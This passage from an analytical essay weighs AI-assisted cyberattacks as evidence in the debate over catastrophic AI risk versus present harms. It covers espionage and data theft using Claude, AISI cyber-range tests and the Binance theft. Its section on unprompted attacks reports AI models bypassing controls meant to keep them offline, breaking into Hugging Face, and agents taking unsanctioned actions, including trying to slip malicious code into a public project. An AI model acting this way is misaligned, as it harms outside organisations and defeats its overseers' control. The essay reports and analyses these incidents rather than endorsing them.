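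It may not matter much whether Claude did half of the work or nine-tenths. A hypothetical gang that attacks 30 organisations a year and gets into 20 per cent of them has six victims. If AI lets the gang attack 300 organisations, but makes so many mistakes that only 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, the gang has 15 victims. Unreliable AI can therefore do a lot of damage, provided that failed attempts take little time or money.

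### The cases of 2026

The best-documented cases since then come from the same Anthropic review that described the five biology cases. It covers December 2025 to August 2026.

The most extensive case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. Its operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly ministries, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They took email records from at least eight of them, along with the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

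Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. In another attack, they collected access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes two Chinese undergraduates, whose automated system found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month, and a lone activist who targeted European political parties.

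Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The undergraduates and the activist are decent evidence for this, but ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts, and some of its victims would probably have lost their data without AI. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, which aren't typical. It found no one using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the cyber cases, and the damage came from models weaker than the best available. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have worked, or some attackers may have escaped notice.

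A larger and less selective sample comes from Anthropic, which studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3 per cent of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. This shows what banned users were doing, but not how common such users are or how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

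### What governments have measured

Almost everything known about these attacks comes from a company that also sells AI for defending against them. Government tests are a useful check, although the testers depend on companies for access to closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most test results.

One of its measures is a time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute thought that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, that is the difference between growth of

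2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. They succeeded so consistently on the longest tasks that the institute could no longer measure their horizons properly. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the exact rate of growth is quite uncertain, but horizons are clearly getting longer.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps without help.

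| Range | The simulated network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended; about 20 hours' work for an expert | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

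The newest results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. They matter most because sceptics could fairly object that the earlier ranges had no real defences and let the model start inside the network. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours and that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

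AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so a criminal with an ordinary account shouldn't expect the same help. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. One attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Claude models closest to it.

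If that gap holds, people will be able to download something like GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, but it may not hold. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But on 41 harder tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 fully succeeded on any, while leading American models fully succeeded on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

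These tests are better evidence about real attacks than the written virology tests are about real outbreaks. A model that breaks into a simulated network is carrying out the intrusion itself, whereas somebody would still have to do the laboratory work after a model answered questions about viruses. However, a simulated network can't fully reproduce an organisation whose staff notice the intruder and respond.

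Theft and catastrophe come out differently on the four tests.

| Test | Theft and spying with AI | A catastrophic attack with AI, such as a long national blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | Yes | No |
| Have researchers measured the capability? | Yes | Partly, on simulated networks |
| Do people know the causal steps? | Yes | Mostly, though not how far the damage would spread |
| Do responsible bodies accept costs to prevent it? | Yes | Yes |

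A catastrophic cyberattack is plausible, because people have come fairly close to one without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malware called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. AI would add to the risk even if it only made attacks like this easier to carry out.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AI companies go further when they filter requests about hacking, because the filters can also turn away paying customers who test their own networks for a living.

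### Hijacked tools and unprompted attacks

People use "AI cyberattack" to mean criminals or spies using AI, intruders taking over a victim's own AI tool, or AI agents attacking without being told to. Only the first is the kind of misuse the advocates' reply depends on, in which a capable model makes it easier to do harm.

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how easily people confuse them. Hackers took $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a prediction that many more AI attacks would follow. The exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

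Binance's own account gave AI a smaller part. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), the hackers spent months getting in through sham interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's internal AI tools. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, objected to treating this as an attack by AI. He thought the new element was that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the hackers used one of Binance's AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers, but that every other step was conventional and "none of it required a model."

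Segal has a reason to stress the fake interviews, because he sells a product that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, but his reading fits what Binance disclosed. The hackers may still have used AI of their own, since people often use tools they don't need. Still, advocates who cite Binance as proof of misuse are citing a case where a stolen password might have worked nearly as well. The loss was more than six times California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, but it probably wouldn't count under that law because people directed the attack throughout.

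Two incidents in July 2026 involved no human attacker. During a hacking test, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it.

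These incidents are relevant to loss of control, though people managed to stop the agents. Britain's AISI later ran simulations to see whether newer models would behave the same way. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Which side do cyberattacks belong to?

The displacement charge depends on a distinction between present harms and catastrophic risk, but cyberattacks fall into both categories. Someone whose card number and identity records end up on a criminal's website has lost privacy and may well lose money to fraud, both standard examples of present harms. A congressional fellow who spends a year working on policy against AI-assisted data theft is therefore addressing a present harm, even if the fellow's funder worries most about catastrophic risk.

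Hung and colleagues' classification of federal documents on AI has the same problem, because it puts cyberattacks in one category with weapons and mass harm. Some of the 112 documents in that category may be about everyday data theft, so counting them all as attention to catastrophic risk would be wrong.

Anthropic's threat intelligence team is a good example of how work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms can complement each other. The team that investigated the biology cases also found fake dating apps built to defraud their users and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Few critics from AI ethics would call work on the surveillance of dissidents a distraction. The team needs much the same access to account records for all these investigations.

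Critics would object that advocates can't count stolen card records as both a present harm and evidence that catastrophic risk is concrete. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe will also want to protect power grids first, while someone who mainly cares about present harms may start with hospitals, small businesses and people who fall for scams. Neither approach will help an applicant whom biased software has rejected.

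Cybersecurity also fits badly with the claim that catastrophic risk is neglected. Hacking has been a crime in the United States since the 1980s and in Britain since 1990. Both countries have agencies that defend networks and police who investigate intrusions, and organisations around the world spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on security. If returns are logarithmic and two fields are equal in scale and tractability, an extra $1 million would do 4,000 times as much good in a field that gets $50 million a year as in one that gets $200 billion.

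An advocate can answer that companies spend most of this money protecting themselves. Much of the software they rely on comes from projects with a few maintainers, often unpaid, and in the British incident the last defence was one person reading a proposed change carefully. Government testing of new models is also tiny by comparison. A donor could do a lot to fill these gaps with a small grant. But a critic can find equally small gaps in work on biased software, so their size doesn't favour either side.

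This leaves advocates with a trade-off between arguing that a risk is well evidenced and arguing that it is neglected. Cyberattacks are the best-proven kind of misuse, but they already have by far the most laws and specialists devoted to them. Far fewer address loss of control, and there is much less evidence that it could end in catastrophe.

### From misuse to extinction

Raji and Venkatasubramanian mainly criticized talk of extinction and other cataclysms, and proof that spies use Claude doesn't answer that criticism. A cyberattack would have to do something very unusual to threaten humanity's survival. People can rebuild networks and restore data from backups, and most of NotPetya's victims were working again within weeks. A long failure of power and water could kill a great many people, which is a good reason to worry about catastrophe, but extinction would require further steps that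 were not part of any of the 2025 or 2026 cases.

Misuse doesn't establish loss of control either, because it shows a model doing what its user wanted. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that loss of control is a serious danger. They would expect criminals to use AI whether or not it is, so news of another AI-assisted theft should leave them at 10 per cent. An unprompted attack is different. If they think such an incident is twice as likely in a world where the danger is serious, their estimate should rise to

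(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%.

The "twice" is invented, and the right figure is open to argument. AISI acknowledges that it partly enabled what happened by leaving internet access on and the safety filters off, and that some tasks wrongly seemed impossible to solve as intended. A critic could reasonably put the ratio close to one, but a ratio of exactly one isn't easy to defend, because AISI also found the behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to finish the task properly.

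The capability tests partly support the case for taking loss of control seriously. One reason for dismissing it in 2023 was that language models were too weak to do much harm on their own, which is hard to maintain after Zero Energy. The other reason was that nobody had shown why a model would act against people's wishes in a way they couldn't stop, and tests of hacking skill don't address that.

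The policies also differ. A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are, filtering their requests and banning accounts. None of this would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI had never released. Preventing that takes rules about how companies use models internally, and a senator could be convinced by every case of AI-assisted theft and still see no need for such rules.
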